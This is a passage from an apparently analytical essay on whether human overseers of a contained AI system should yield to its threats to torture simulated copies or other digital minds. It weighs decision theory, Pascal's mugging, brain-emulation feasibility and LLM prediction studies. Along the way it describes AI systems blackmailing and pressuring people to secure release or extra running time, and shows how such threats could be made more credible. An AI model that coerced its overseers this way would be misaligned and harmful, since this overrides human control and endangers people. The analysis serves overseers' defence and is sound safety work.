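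Armstrong adds the idea of a "self-confirming linking" for people who aren't exact copies. This is a belief about how two people's choices are related that comes true if both hold it. "We will choose the same" can be such a belief, but "We will choose differently" can't be one for identical people, because they would reason from it in the same way and make the same choice. An agent who follows the theory adopts self-confirming linkings with anyone else who would do the same, and then maximises expected value. Armstrong presents this as a useful way to secure certain gains and doesn't claim it is the ideal theory of choice.

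He works with bets, but the same steps apply to a copy threat. Let *q* again be an outsider's credence that *N* copies exist, and assume that every copy gives the same answer as the original.

An overseer devoted to containment refuses, because conceding damages containment whether or not copies exist. An overseer who cares about total welfare concedes only if the copies' expected suffering, *q* × *N* × *v* × *T*, exceeds everyone's expected loss from conceding. An overseer who cares about average welfare divides both by the number of people in the world, so extra copies count for less and less once they outnumber everyone else.

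A physically selfish overseer concedes if *q* × *N* × *v* × *T* exceeds *R*, which is the concession inequality with *p* taken from self-indication. A psychologically selfish overseer uses the same inequality with *p* taken from self-sampling. When *q* is small and *N* is large, that overseer concedes if *q* × *v* × *T* exceeds about *R*. Armstrong's approach thus turns the dispute about credences into a choice between two kinds of selfishness.

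The table applies this to the earlier example, with a million claimed copies and *q* at one in a million. The assumed chance of killing all eight billion people is 10 percent for release and one in a billion for one more hour of running time.

| What the overseer cares about | Demand: release | Demand: one more hour |
|---|---|---|
| Containing the system | Refuse | Refuse |
| Everyone's total welfare | Refuse | Concede |
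| Everyone's average welfare | Refuse | Concede |
| Themselves (psychologically selfish) | Refuse | Concede |
| Themselves (physically selfish) | Concede | Concede |

Measured by total welfare, the expected loss is 100 lifetimes from refusing, 800 million from release, and eight from the extra hour. This overseer should release the system only if it claims roughly eight trillion copies or more, with no drop in *q*.

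The numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend much on them. Most kinds of concern for others support refusing a demand when complying could be catastrophic, but support refusal much less firmly when the demand looks trivial. These calculations also treat each demand as a single event rather than comparing policies, so they leave out the possibility that conceding once encourages the next demand.

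### When refusing is only bad news

Paul Almond, a reader of Armstrong's boxed-AI post, suggested a nastier version of the threat. The AI says that unless the overseer releases it, it will create several million thinking beings, put each through a conversation like the overseer's, and torture them whatever they answer. Almond says the beings don't have to resemble the overseer or even be human, so the AI doesn't need brain scans.

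A simulated being can't save itself by conceding, so *v* is zero and the concession inequality never favours conceding. Almond's argument depends instead on what you could infer from each answer you might give. The AI creates the simulated beings only if the person outside the simulation refuses. If you refuse, that person must have refused, because either you are that person or you are a simulated being who exists only because of that refusal. There are then millions of simulated beings and one person outside, so you are almost certainly doomed.

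If you concede, perhaps the person outside conceded too, in which case the AI created no copies and you are safe. Conceding would be better news than refusing, so an overseer who follows evidential decision theory may concede.

Conceding is better news than refusing, and how much better depends on how many of the simulated beings would concede. Suppose the person outside is equally likely to concede or refuse, and 1 percent of a million simulated beings would concede. Under self-sampling, someone who concedes can be about 99 percent sure of being outside. Under self-indication, that person's chance of being outside is about 1 in 10,000, because 10,000 simulated beings concede and at most one person outside does. If everyone would make the same choice, conceding is excellent news under both assumptions.

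Almond also considered a button that starts a huge number of simulations, each containing a being with the same button. By this reasoning, pressing it would be strong evidence that you were already in one of the simulations. If you had programmed them so that a billion dollars appeared five minutes after the press, you should then expect to see the money, though it is hard to believe that anyone could get rich this way.

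*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) illustrates a similar mistake with a numerical case called Evidential Blackmail. An AI that trades on the stock market thinks there is a 0.4 percent chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher known for honesty finds out whether there is a scandal, and can perfectly predict the trader's behaviour from its source code. The researcher then demands $100 million only if either there is a scandal or the trader will pay, but not both. The researcher's message explains this rule.

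Once the message has arrived, paying would mean there is no scandal and the trader loses only $100 million, while refusing would mean there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. Evidential decision theory therefore recommends paying. Causal decision theory recommends refusing, because paying has no effect on whether there is a scandal.

| | Scandal (0.4%) | No scandal (99.6%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
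| Trader that pays | No message, loses $150 million | Message, loses $100 million | $100.2 million |
| Trader that refuses | Message, loses $150 million | No message, loses nothing | $0.6 million |

The trader that pays suffers just as many scandals and also hands over $100 million almost every time there isn't one.

Knowing herself well doesn't help the evidential reasoner. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), by Yudkowsky and Soares, examines a similar case in which the bad news is a termite infestation. She pays even if she already knows that she will, and refuses only if she gives paying a probability of zero, so that she can't even consider it.

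Almond's threat exploits the same weakness where the overseer's own fate is concerned. Refusing can't move someone from the real world into a simulation, just as paying can't undo a scandal. But if the overseer is the person outside the simulation, refusing would cause the AI to create and torture other beings. An overseer who cares about those beings has an ordinary causal reason to concede, and has to weigh it against the damage that releasing the AI would do, as in any hostage situation.

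Causal reasoners can be extorted too. In a companion case from Soares and Fallenstein, the researcher first plants a destructive computer virus and then demands money to stop it. A causal trader pays, because by then paying prevents a larger loss.

### When a copy's answer affects the original

A copy's answer can't release the real system, but it might still have effects outside the simulation. The system could test its threat on a copy and threaten the original only if the copy concedes. The copy would then protect the original by refusing.

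Philosophers have studied this kind of influence through Newcomb's problem. You can take either an opaque box alone or both it and a transparent box containing $1,000. A predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted that you would take only that one. Otherwise the opaque box is empty. Causal decision theory normally recommends taking both boxes, because your choice can't change what is already in them.

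But the predictor may have made its prediction by simulating you, and you may be the simulation. In that case your choice *does* determine whether the money goes into the box. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, calculate the result for someone with equal credence in being real and being simulated. Taking one box is better by

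0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

so causal decision theory (the CDT of their title) now recommends it. This is also the best prior policy, the one you would have chosen before the situation arose.

The paper examines how far this agreement extends by allowing policies that involve chance, such as conceding 10 percent of the time, and letting other parts of the world depend on the agent's policy. It proves that if this dependence is smooth (differentiable), credences can always be assigned so that causal reasoning permits the best prior policy. The agent may have to treat a prediction as something they could *be*, even if the predictor runs no literal simulation.

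Causal reasoning permits a policy if someone who expects to follow it sees no gain in departing from it. Several policies can pass this test, so permitting the best policy is weaker than recommending it. In one example, twins accused of a bank robbery each decide whether to testify against the other. Causal reasoning permits a twin to stay silent about 88 percent of the time, which is the best policy, but it also permits staying silent about 36 percent of the time, which is the worst.

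Cooper and colleagues also show that the result can fail if the dependence has sudden jumps. A system that threatened everyone with more than a 50 percent chance of conceding, and nobody else, would create such a jump.

A more important limitation for an overseer is that these analyses give an agent the same goal whether it is real or simulated. The simulated chooser in Newcomb's problem wants the real person to get the money, but under a copy threat each copy has something of its own to lose.

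In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) thinks people should take both boxes if the predictor relies on statistical patterns, such as how similar people have chosen. He argues that near-perfect prediction would require simulating the person's thoughts, and that causal reasoning then favours one box, provided that the simulated chooser cares about the real one. A chooser who cares only about itself has nothing to gain if it is simulated, since the predictor will presumably end the simulation whatever it chooses. It should therefore decide as if it were real and, on causal grounds, take both boxes.

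Neal finds such indifference bizarre and doubts that it is coherent, because people change from minute to minute, and someone who cared only about the present "me" would have no reason to care about their own future. If he is right, few overseers are as selfish as the concession inequality assumes, and a copy whose answer guides the system should count the harm to the original as a reason not to concede.

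That alone wouldn't make refusal the better choice. In the earlier example with *p* at one half, conceding would lose at most 0.1 lifetimes in expectation, up from 0.05, compared with 50 for refusing. Concern for everyone else makes a much bigger difference, because with the same even chance of being the original, the expected loss from release would be 400 million lifetimes.

Neal also gives a reason not to assume that the real person and the simulations must make the same choice. Suppose the predictor runs three simulations and follows the majority. The best policy is then to take one box with a probability of about 99.98 percent and both boxes otherwise. This beats always taking one box by only eight cents on average, but the real person and the simulations will sometimes choose differently even though they all follow the same policy.

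He sets aside the possibility that there may be no real participant at all, though he says it would worry him in real life. If an overseer's whole situation were fabricated, with no original behind it, conceding would endanger nobody and refusing might bring suffering, so self-interest would favour conceding. An overseer who cares only about the task could still refuse, because refusing would protect the task if there is an original and would not harm it if there isn't.

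## Could the system make the copies, and would it carry out the threat?

A copy threat conflates the ability to predict what an overseer will do with the ability to create conscious minds that have the overseer's experience. Language models can already do some of the predicting, but nobody is close to creating such minds, which is the best reason an overseer has for thinking that the copies don't exist.

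*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) draws a similar line between simulation and emulation. A simulation gives the same outputs as a brain, while an emulation also reproduces the internal processes that generate them, at some chosen level of detail. The copies in a copy threat have to be emulations. The report illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but if you asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably make one up. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it didn't.

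### Copying a brain

Work on fruit flies shows how far brain simulation has come. In March 2026, the company Eon Systems presented a model of a fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and about fifty million connections, that makes a simulated body walk and groom itself. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), the model cannot form memories. A copied overseer would at least have to remember the conversation from start to finish. *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes a map of a male fly's whole central nervous system.

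A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, more than 600,000 times as many as the fly model has. The largest piece of human brain mapped in enough detail to show individual connections is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 percent of a whole brain. Software identified some 16,000 cells in it, and people had checked only 104 of them when the researchers released the map.

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that scanning an entire human brain at this level of detail would produce 2 to 2.8 zettabytes of data (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes). At current speeds, finishing within ten years would take about 30,000 electron microscopes. A companion document, *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), gives a budget of $100 billion for a map of a human brain and identifies experimental data, rather than hardware or algorithms, as the main barrier to better models.

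A more basic problem is that nobody can map a living overseer's brain this finely with present methods in order to copy it. Researchers have to preserve the brain after death and cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick.

A wiring map isn't enough either, because it doesn't show how strongly the neurons affect one another. To learn that, researchers need recordings from living brains, and in humans the best electrodes pick up a few hundred neurons at a time. Zanichelli and colleagues suspect that recording every neuron in a human brain will never be possible. The University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy* also identifies measuring the living brain as the fundamental limit on a faithful copy. Stanford researchers plan to spend five years collecting data for a digital twin of the human brain, but The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin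 of human* (2026) reports doubts about whether it is feasible or useful.

Computing power is less of an obstacle. One team has simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,012 graphics processors, although it based the wiring on brain scans too coarse to show single neurons, so the result wasn't a copy of anyone. The simulation ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time. At that speed, a copy would take more than five hours to live through five minutes of conversation, and the thousand years of torture in Armstrong's story would take at least 65,000 years, though the copy wouldn't notice the delay.

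Hardware limits how many copies a system could run. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse neuron takes 0.3 to 4 million calculations a second and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. If human neurons need the same, simulating one human brain takes roughly 26 to 344 million billion calculations a second and 1.3 to 2.6 million gigabytes. The largest processor they mention holds 288 gigabytes, so one copy would need the memory of about 4,500 to 9,000 of them. A million copies would need more than four billion processors, unless the copies could share memory. These figures are rough because nobody knows how much biological detail a faithful emulation needs, but they show why an overseer's credence should fall steeply as the claimed number of copies rises.

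The Allen Institute, a neuroscience research centre, thinks emulating a human brain is likely a few decades away. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* predicts that the first emulations of flies or fish larvae will come within years, and that human ones would need an enormous investment. Advanced AI could shorten these timetables by speeding up scanning and analysis, but it would still need somebody to measure the overseer's brain, and the overseer would probably know if that had happened.

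The same difficulty affects threats to make the copies later. If a future system scanned the overseer's brain after their death, the scan would record the brain as it was at the end of their life, not as it was during the conversation. To make a copy relive the conversation, the system would have to remove every memory the overseer had formed since.

### Why a conversation doesn't supply the data

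The diary example suggests that even a very capable system could not work out an overseer's mind from what they type, because many different brains could have produced the same text. Text also holds far less information than a brain. Estimates for the number of connections in a human brain range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, and storing even one bit for each would take at least 12.5 terabytes. Ten million words of email, far more than most people ever write, take up about 60 megabytes, less than a two-hundred-thousandth of that.

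This comparison exaggerates what the system would have to learn from the text, since human brains have a lot in common and the system could learn the common part from other sources. But it couldn't learn from those sources what makes this overseer different from other people, including thousands of memories they have never mentioned to anyone. If a copy lacked those memories, the overseer could not mistake its state for their own.

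But the overseer knows all this evidence through memory, and a copy would remember reading the same reports about fruit flies. If nobody can fabricate memories from scratch, as Elga assumes, the overseer can still rely on the evidence, because even a copy would remember what the original really learned about neuroscience. And if people can't be copied in the original's world, there are no copies with those memories.

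If a system *could* invent memories, it could give a simulated overseer false memories of reports that brain emulation was decades away. But to believe this had happened, the overseer would have to imagine a real world quite unlike the one they remember. This is the brain-in-a-vat possibility, which Elga's principle doesn't cover, and a message on a screen is very little evidence for it.

### Would a copy be conscious?

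Even if an emulation behaved exactly like the overseer, the person facing the threat could be that emulation only if it were conscious. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively propose that a sufficiently accurate emulation of a human brain would be conscious. They think consciousness depends on the right computational structures and processes, whether these run on neurons or on silicon.

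John Searle, whose view they reject, argued in 1980 that running a program is not enough to produce a mind. In his best-known example, a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following written rules, without understanding the messages. Searle also pointed out that a computer simulation of a fire doesn't burn anything down.

If Searle is right, a conscious overseer must be the original. An unconscious copy would type the same argument, but the overseer does not doubt that they have experiences. Philosophers have argued about Searle's view for more than forty years without settling it. An overseer who gives it even odds can halve their credence in being a copy, but this matters little when other parts of the estimate vary by factors of a million.

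Bostrom and Shulman think that running the same program twice produces twice as much conscious experience as running it once. Someone who thinks that identical runs produce only one experience would count a million identical copies as one. Under self-indication, this view would remove most of the advantage a system gets from claiming large numbers of copies, unless it could make the copies differ in ways they wouldn't notice.

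Threats against people who are not copies of the overseer would be easier to carry out than threats against copies, since Bostrom and Shulman think that some AIs built quite differently from brains could be conscious. They think it isn't obvious whether present systems are conscious. An overseer can therefore be much more confident that they are the original than that the system has nobody to hurt.

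### Predicting an overseer without copying them

Researchers measure how well language models imitate particular people by building "digital twins". They give a model a lot of information about one person, then compare its answers to further questions with that person's.

Early results looked impressive. In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues built simulated twins of more than 1,000 people from two-hour interviews. They scored each twin relative to how consistently the person repeated their own answers, so a score of 1 would mean the twin matched the person's answers as well as the person did when asked again. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that the twins scored 0.83 on a general survey of American attitudes, and 0.86 when the researchers added the person's survey answers. Models that knew only demographic facts such as age and sex scored 0.74. The twins scored 0.66 in economic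 games, which are closer to a decision with something at stake.

Another project, Twin-2K-500, collected answers to more than 500 questions from each of over 2,000 people. According to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), the project's digital twins predicted held-back answers with 71.7 percent accuracy, about 87.7 percent of the human benchmark.

These percentages are weaker evidence about individuals than they seem. For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran 19 new studies with 1,784 returning Twin-2K-500 participants. The accuracy score measures how close each twin's answer was to the person's, relative to the range of the scale. If the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin scores 83 percent.

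| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 answers | 74.8% | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic facts | 74.6% | 0.15 |
| Nothing | 73.4% | 0.08 |
| (Random answers) | 62.9% | 0.00 |

Giving the twins hundreds of answers about someone's personality, reasoning and preferences did not make them statistically significantly more accurate than giving them 14 demographic facts. The answers did help somewhat in telling people apart, but a correlation of 0.20 is weak.

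Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, found much the same with 14,000 synthetic respondents, each built from one real participant in a European survey. The synthetic answers correlated with the real participant's at 0.28 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini. Both models came much closer to the typical answer for someone with that background, and asking them repeatedly didn't recover the individual's answers. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) also warns that a low average error is not evidence that a model has captured a particular person.

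None of these studies tested how people respond to threats, and stronger models might do better than the ones tested. A system can also guess a single yes-or-no answer without knowing the overseer well. If nine in ten overseers refuse, a system that always predicts refusal will be right nine times in ten. An overseer should therefore take "I predicted what you would say" much more seriously than "I have copied you".

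But a correct prediction is poor evidence that the system has copied someone. Neal argued that only near-perfect prediction would require simulating a person's thoughts, and these twins are far from perfect. They predict from patterns in what similar people say. Insurers' tables also rely on data about similar people, and the twins give an overseer no more reason than those tables do to wonder whether they are a simulation.

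### AI agents have better reason to wonder

The doubt that a copy threat tries to create in humans arises more naturally for AI agents, because developers can run many copies of an agent, erase its memory and put it in test environments that look like its ordinary work. Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* that an agent in this position may know how the world works, including that people simulate agents like it, and be unsure only whether it is in a simulation now. Dr. Evil has the same kind of self-locating uncertainty. A human who discovered that they were simulated would have to change their whole picture of the world, so Kovarik and colleagues think the question of whether humans are simulated is entirely different.

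They illustrate the effect of this uncertainty with a device that lets two agents watch a simulation of their own encounter before they act. The simulated agents have the same device, so they also watch a simulation, and so on. Each time, there is a 1 percent chance that the device doesn't run another simulation, which keeps the chain from going on forever. On average there are 99 simulated encounters for each real one. An agent in an encounter is therefore very likely to be in a simulation, where cheating gains it nothing and may cause the agents further up the chain to stop cooperating. This can give two agents who would otherwise cheat each other good reason to cooperate.

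The agents in this model care only about what happens in the real world, unlike the victim of a copy threat. Even so, Kovarik and colleagues note that one agent could use the device to extort unfair terms from the other.

A system has some reason to hesitate before it makes a copy threat, because the overseer, the terminal and the apparent chance of release might all be part of a test of whether it makes threats. But this doubt doesn't always stop a system from pressuring people. In the AISI tests, an agent that may have thought it was in a fictional exercise put pressure on a real person.

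### Would the system punish a refusal?

Even if a system could make the copies, it would still need a reason to hurt the ones that refuse. Once a copy has refused, torturing it takes computing time and gains the system nothing. Sparing a copy that concedes gains it nothing either. Whether a known policy of refusal would discourage a system from making the threat is a separate question.

A system that could run accurate emulations of the overseer might do better to use them to find out in advance what the overseer would respond to. It would then have little need for a threat that most people find outlandish, so the threat is some evidence that the system can't run such emulations.

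The overseer also can't see whether any punishment happens. Bostrom and Shulman worry that people could mistreat digital minds invisibly inside a privately owned computer. They suggest using other digital minds as inspectors, which would have full access to the machine, report any crime, and then discard their other memories of the inspection. No such inspectors exist yet. Colleagues can check whether the system has access to thousands of spare processors, but that is evidence about whether copies exist, not about how the system treats them.

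Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a lecture he first gave in 1959, described the general problem. The victim can resist or comply, and the threatener can then accept the result or punish. Punishing is usually costly or irrational, so threats have a built-in implausibility that the threatener has to overcome. Ellsberg listed four main ways to do it:

1. Bind yourself irrevocably to punishing.
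2. Put up a forfeit that you lose if you don't punish.
3. Make the victim unsure what would be rational.
4. Appear to be irrational, or actually be so.

A system in conversation would find it hard to convince an overseer that it was bound to carry out its threat. It could say that it was, or display a program that punishes refusal automatically, but the overseer couldn't tell whether the program was running and could decline to look at it. A system that its operators can switch off, retrain or delete also can't guarantee what it will do later.

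Forfeits are no easier to arrange, because the system has little to stake that the overseer could take away. Human extortionists often have their reputation at stake, since people soon stop believing one who never follows through. But reputation depends on other people finding out. If nobody can see whether the copies suffered, the system doesn't lose credibility by sparing them or gain any by torturing them.

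The other two methods need only words. A copy threat already tends to leave people unsure what would be rational, because it draws on disputes about belief and choice that experts haven't settled. A system can also sound spiteful or unhinged with almost no effort, which is a good reason to give that tone little weight.

Seeming irrational can also weaken the system's threat. A system that seems irrational enough to torture people for no gain might torture them whether or not they concede, and in that case a selfish overseer would have no reason to concede.

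### How often language models back their threats

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, a model publicly announced what it intended to do and privately chose its actual move. Payne counted 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do X, I will do Y". The opponent de-escalated on the next turn after 77 of them, or 27 percent.

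In the 77 de-escalations, the models only became less aggressive. They had eight options for making concessions, from minor ones to complete surrender, and never chose any of them. The figure also doesn't show that the threats caused the change, since an opponent might have eased off anyway. And because the targets were other language models, it is weak evidence of how a frightened person would react.

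The models' actions matched their announcements about 70 percent of the time on average:

| Model | Conditional threats | Actions that matched announcements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 241 | 72–75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 34 | 72–75% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 50% |

Models sometimes did more than they had announced. Of Claude's most aggressive actions, 60 percent went further than it had announced and none fell short. GPT-5.2 made most of the threats but consistently took weaker action than it had threatened, so its opponents learned to discount what it said. But when a scenario set a deadline and GPT-5.2 was about to lose, it escalated sharply, and opponents who had relied on its record of restraint lost.

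Payne's results give overseers a reason to treat threats of visible, practical harm as real rather than as bluffs, especially from a system that is about to be shut down. But in the crises, carrying out a threat could win territory, and the opponent saw it happen. Torturing hidden copies would bring the system no such gain, and the overseer wouldn't see it.

Anthropic's blackmail experiment differs from a copy threat in the same way. Claude Opus 4 had emails that revealed the affair, and the executive knew the affair was real. The 96 percent figure also counts threats made, not threats carried out.

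Doubt about punishment can change what a self-interested overseer has reason to do. In the earlier example, where the chance of punishment was 10 percent, such an overseer had reason to release the system once their credence in being a copy passed about 1 in 1,000. If the chance of punishment is only 1 in 1,000, that threshold rises to about 1 in 11. But if the system asks only for one more hour of running time, the threshold is still only about one in a billion.

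## Enormous stakes and arguments an overseer cannot refute

An overseer who knows how far away brain emulation is can reply that a copy threat is almost certainly a bluff. Without disputing this, the system can threaten more people, which takes no extra effort. If the overseer thinks there is a one in a trillion chance that the threat is real, a threat to kill a trillion people has the same expected harm as one certain death. At the same odds, a threat to kill a billion trillion people has a billion times the expected harm.

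### Pascal's mugging

*Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky, 2007) imagines a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. 3^3 is 27, 3^^3 is about 7.6 trillion, and 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents (3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3, and so on) about 7.6 trillion layers high. 3^^^^3 is far larger still, yet it takes only six characters to write.

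Yudkowsky was thinking of formal methods that base a hypothesis's starting probability on the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Adding a few symbols to the program makes the hypothesis somewhat less likely but can multiply the number of victims by a vastly larger factor. He expected most people to laugh at the stranger, but he worried that an AI built to maximise expected value would pay. He admitted that he had no satisfactory solution.

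The name refers to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven makes it worth believing in God. *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) retells the problem as a dialogue between Pascal and a mugger who has forgotten his gun. The mugger offers that, if Pascal hands over his wallet, he will return the next day and repay many times the money in it. Pascal reasons sensibly at first, giving the mugger a 1 in 1,000 chance of repaying ten times the money and a much lower chance of repaying 2,000 times.

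The mugger then changes the question. He says he has magic powers that can deliver any amount of happiness, and asks how likely it is that he has them and would use them to keep *any* promise he made. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. Only now does the mugger name the reward, which is 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life in return for a wallet worth one happy day. Pascal's expected gain is

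(1,000 quadrillion ÷ 10 quadrillion) − 1 = 99 days

and he hands over the wallet.

The same method works on an overseer. In the earlier example, releasing the system had an expected cost of 800 million lives. Suppose the overseer gives a credence of one in 10 quadrillion to the claim that the system can kill any number of simulated people and will do so only if the overseer refuses. By expected value, conceding becomes the better choice once the number of victims passes

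800 million × 10 quadrillion = 8 × 10^24

so the system threatens 10^25. If it wants only one more hour of running time, which had an expected cost of eight lives, 10^17 victims are enough.

Pascal made the mugger's task easy by committing to a probability before he heard how large the stakes were. An overseer can at least decline to give the system any probabilities, but still has to decide what to think once the system names the stakes.

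### When the victims are other simulated people

The people in Yudkowsky's story are not copies of the person being mugged, so the threat gives that person no reason to doubt who they are and relies only on their compassion. This also removes the limit on what the system can gain by naming a larger number, since the total suffering has no upper bound.

The system doesn't need to scan anyone's brain, so it could also threaten harm on a less than astronomical scale, for example by saying it will run a thousand simple digital minds in agony on processors it already controls.

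If an overseer gives that threat a credence of 1 percent and considers the suffering as bad as death, the expected harm is equivalent to ten deaths. That is far less than the 800 million expected deaths from release, but slightly more than the eight expected from an extra hour. Answers to Pascal's mugging do not help here, because neither the probability nor the number is extreme. The overseer has to treat this as an ordinary hostage threat and consider what conceding would encourage. A system that understood this might do better by threatening a believable number of victims and demanding little than by threatening 3^^^^3 victims.

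### Is there a limit to how bad things can get?

The mugger's arithmetic fails if there is a limit to how bad an outcome can be. Suppose no outcome could be worse than 8 × 10^15 deaths, a million times the number of people alive. At a credence of one in 10 quadrillion, the expected harm from refusing is at most 0.8 of a death, however large the threat, so the overseer can refuse even the extra hour.

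Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show the problem with such an answer. In their example, you are on your deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9 percent. Each further trade multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999, and each looks excellent. After 50,000 trades, your ticket is good for 10^50,000 years but has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and you die that night.

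Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has at least one of three unattractive features:

- A *reckless* theory will give up any certain good for an arbitrarily tiny chance of something good enough.
- A *timid* theory sometimes refuses to accept a tiny fall in probability for any increase in the reward, however large.
- A *non-transitive* theory allows A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

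The same trilemma arises for suffering. A series of prospects can start with one certain year of torture, with each step multiplying the years by ten and lowering the probability by 0.1 percent. Each prospect seems worse than the one before. An overseer who would accept the certain year to avoid the last prospect is reckless, and a mugger can exploit this. An overseer who would rather face the last prospect must either give up transitivity or hold that, at some step, no increase in the suffering could outweigh a 0.1 percent fall in its probability.

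A limit on badness makes a theory timid in this way. Beckstead and Thomas are especially sceptical of such a limit, because each additional year of a bad life doesn't seem less bad than the one before. So the best-known answer to Pascal's mugging is weaker against threats than against promises.

They also use a raffle to argue against timidity. A ticket has a 10 percent chance of winning, and if it wins, a machine saves 1,000 lives. A redesigned machine saves 10,000 lives instead, but in 1 percent of wins it malfunctions and saves only 999. The next version saves 100,000 lives, or 998 if it malfunctions. After a thousand such changes, the machine has a 9.9 percent chance of saving 10^1,003 lives and saves nobody if it malfunctions. Every change looks like a clear improvement, but a timid theory can imply that the final machine is no better than the first.

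Another problem with assuming that badness has a limit is that distant events start to matter. The importance of preventing more suffering then depends on how close the universe already is to that limit, so an overseer would have to wonder how much suffering there has been in remote galaxies. If there has been enough, a real threat of mass torture would hardly matter, and neither would the deaths that releasing the system would cause.

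Risk aversion gives an overseer more reason to concede, because people who dislike risk will usually give up more to avoid terrible outcomes. Beckstead and Thomas point out that using attitudes to risk to justify timidity about losses requires an extreme taste for risk.

Recklessness also has serious problems. A reckless theory ranks any chance of an infinite reward, however small, above any certain finite one, so anyone who mentioned eternal torture could sway an overseer who followed it. Being undecided doesn't protect the overseer either. Many philosophers recommend handling uncertainty about which theory is right by maximising expected value across the theories, but Beckstead and Thomas argue that anyone who does this and gives recklessness any credence must be reckless too.

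### Ignoring tiny probabilities

Most people would instinctively treat a chance of one in 10 quadrillion as zero. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli recommended something like this in 1714. In the simplest version, a person sets a probability threshold and ignores every outcome less likely than that.

This version depends on how finely you describe the outcomes. A 50 percent chance of ten happy years can be divided into countless slightly different ways those years could go, each with a probability below the threshold. Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by ignoring the extreme ends of the range of outcomes, except to break ties. They think the repaired rule is still an especially implausible form of timidity.

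A threshold also leads overseers to ignore dangers they are supposed to guard against. In the earlier example, one more hour of running time added one in a billion to the chance of killing everyone. An overseer who ignores anything below one in a million will ignore that risk, and can ignore it again every hour after that. After a million such hours, the added risk is about one in a thousand.

Kaczmarek, in *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, argues that we should look at why something is improbable. He compares two offers. A shifty man promises to cast a spell that will save a quadrillion people in another dimension in return for your pocket change. A warlord promises, for the same price, that if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in seven days, he will release medicine that would save millions of children. Kaczmarek would reject the first offer and accept the second, even if both had the same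 expected value, because snow in Los Angeles is unlikely but fits everything we believe about the weather.

He therefore lets people ignore *outlandish* possibilities, those that could happen only if the world worked in ways they hardly believe possible. Getting ten heads in a row has a probability of 1 in 1,024 but is not outlandish. His principle permits people to ignore the mugger but doesn't require them to. It also doesn't protect them from ordinary lies, since the warlord might keep the medicine even if it snowed.

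This answer is the most useful one for an overseer. It rules out a system's claim to control 10^25 minds from beyond the known universe. The one-in-a-billion risk from an extra hour still counts, because that risk requires no new physics. The answer also rightly doesn't rule out the thousand digital minds in a data centre. Its drawback is that people have often been wrong about what is outlandish. An overseer thinking in 2020 about what AI would do by 2026 might have ignored several things that have since happened.

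### Lowering credence as the number grows

Bostrom's Pascal was right to find a promise of 20,000 livres less believable than one of 100. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, an online essay, proposes a rule that a claim's starting probability should fall in proportion to its size. The expected number of deaths is then the same whatever number the system names, so the system gains nothing by naming a larger one.

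Yudkowsky considered a related rule, which penalises any hypothesis that requires a great deal of computing. He called it "a hack that solves the problem" and asked whether it was true. A rough simulation of one human mind takes far less computing than a universe that runs on quantum physics, so someone who applied the penalty consistently might have to conclude that the galaxies are lights painted on a backdrop.

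An overseer doesn't need such a general rule when a system claims to be using ordinary computers, because the limits of the hardware are already evidence against large numbers. But a system can avoid those limits by saying, like Yudkowsky's stranger, that its power comes from outside our world. Evidence about processors is irrelevant to that story, so the overseer has to rely on the story being outlandish, or on the possibility that conceding would be just as dangerous.

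### Conceding might cause vast harm too

The mugger's calculation includes the tiny chance that refusing causes a catastrophe but omits the tiny chance that conceding does. A reader of Yudkowsky's post objected that the stranger might kill the people even if he got the five dollars, or spare them if he didn't, so the possibilities seemed to cancel out. Another replied that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. A third doubted that this applies to someone with such an obvious motive to lie.

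Let *a* be the probability that refusing causes a vast harm that conceding would have prevented, and *b* the probability of the reverse. If *N* people would suffer in either case, the expected advantage of conceding is

(*a* − *b*) × *N*

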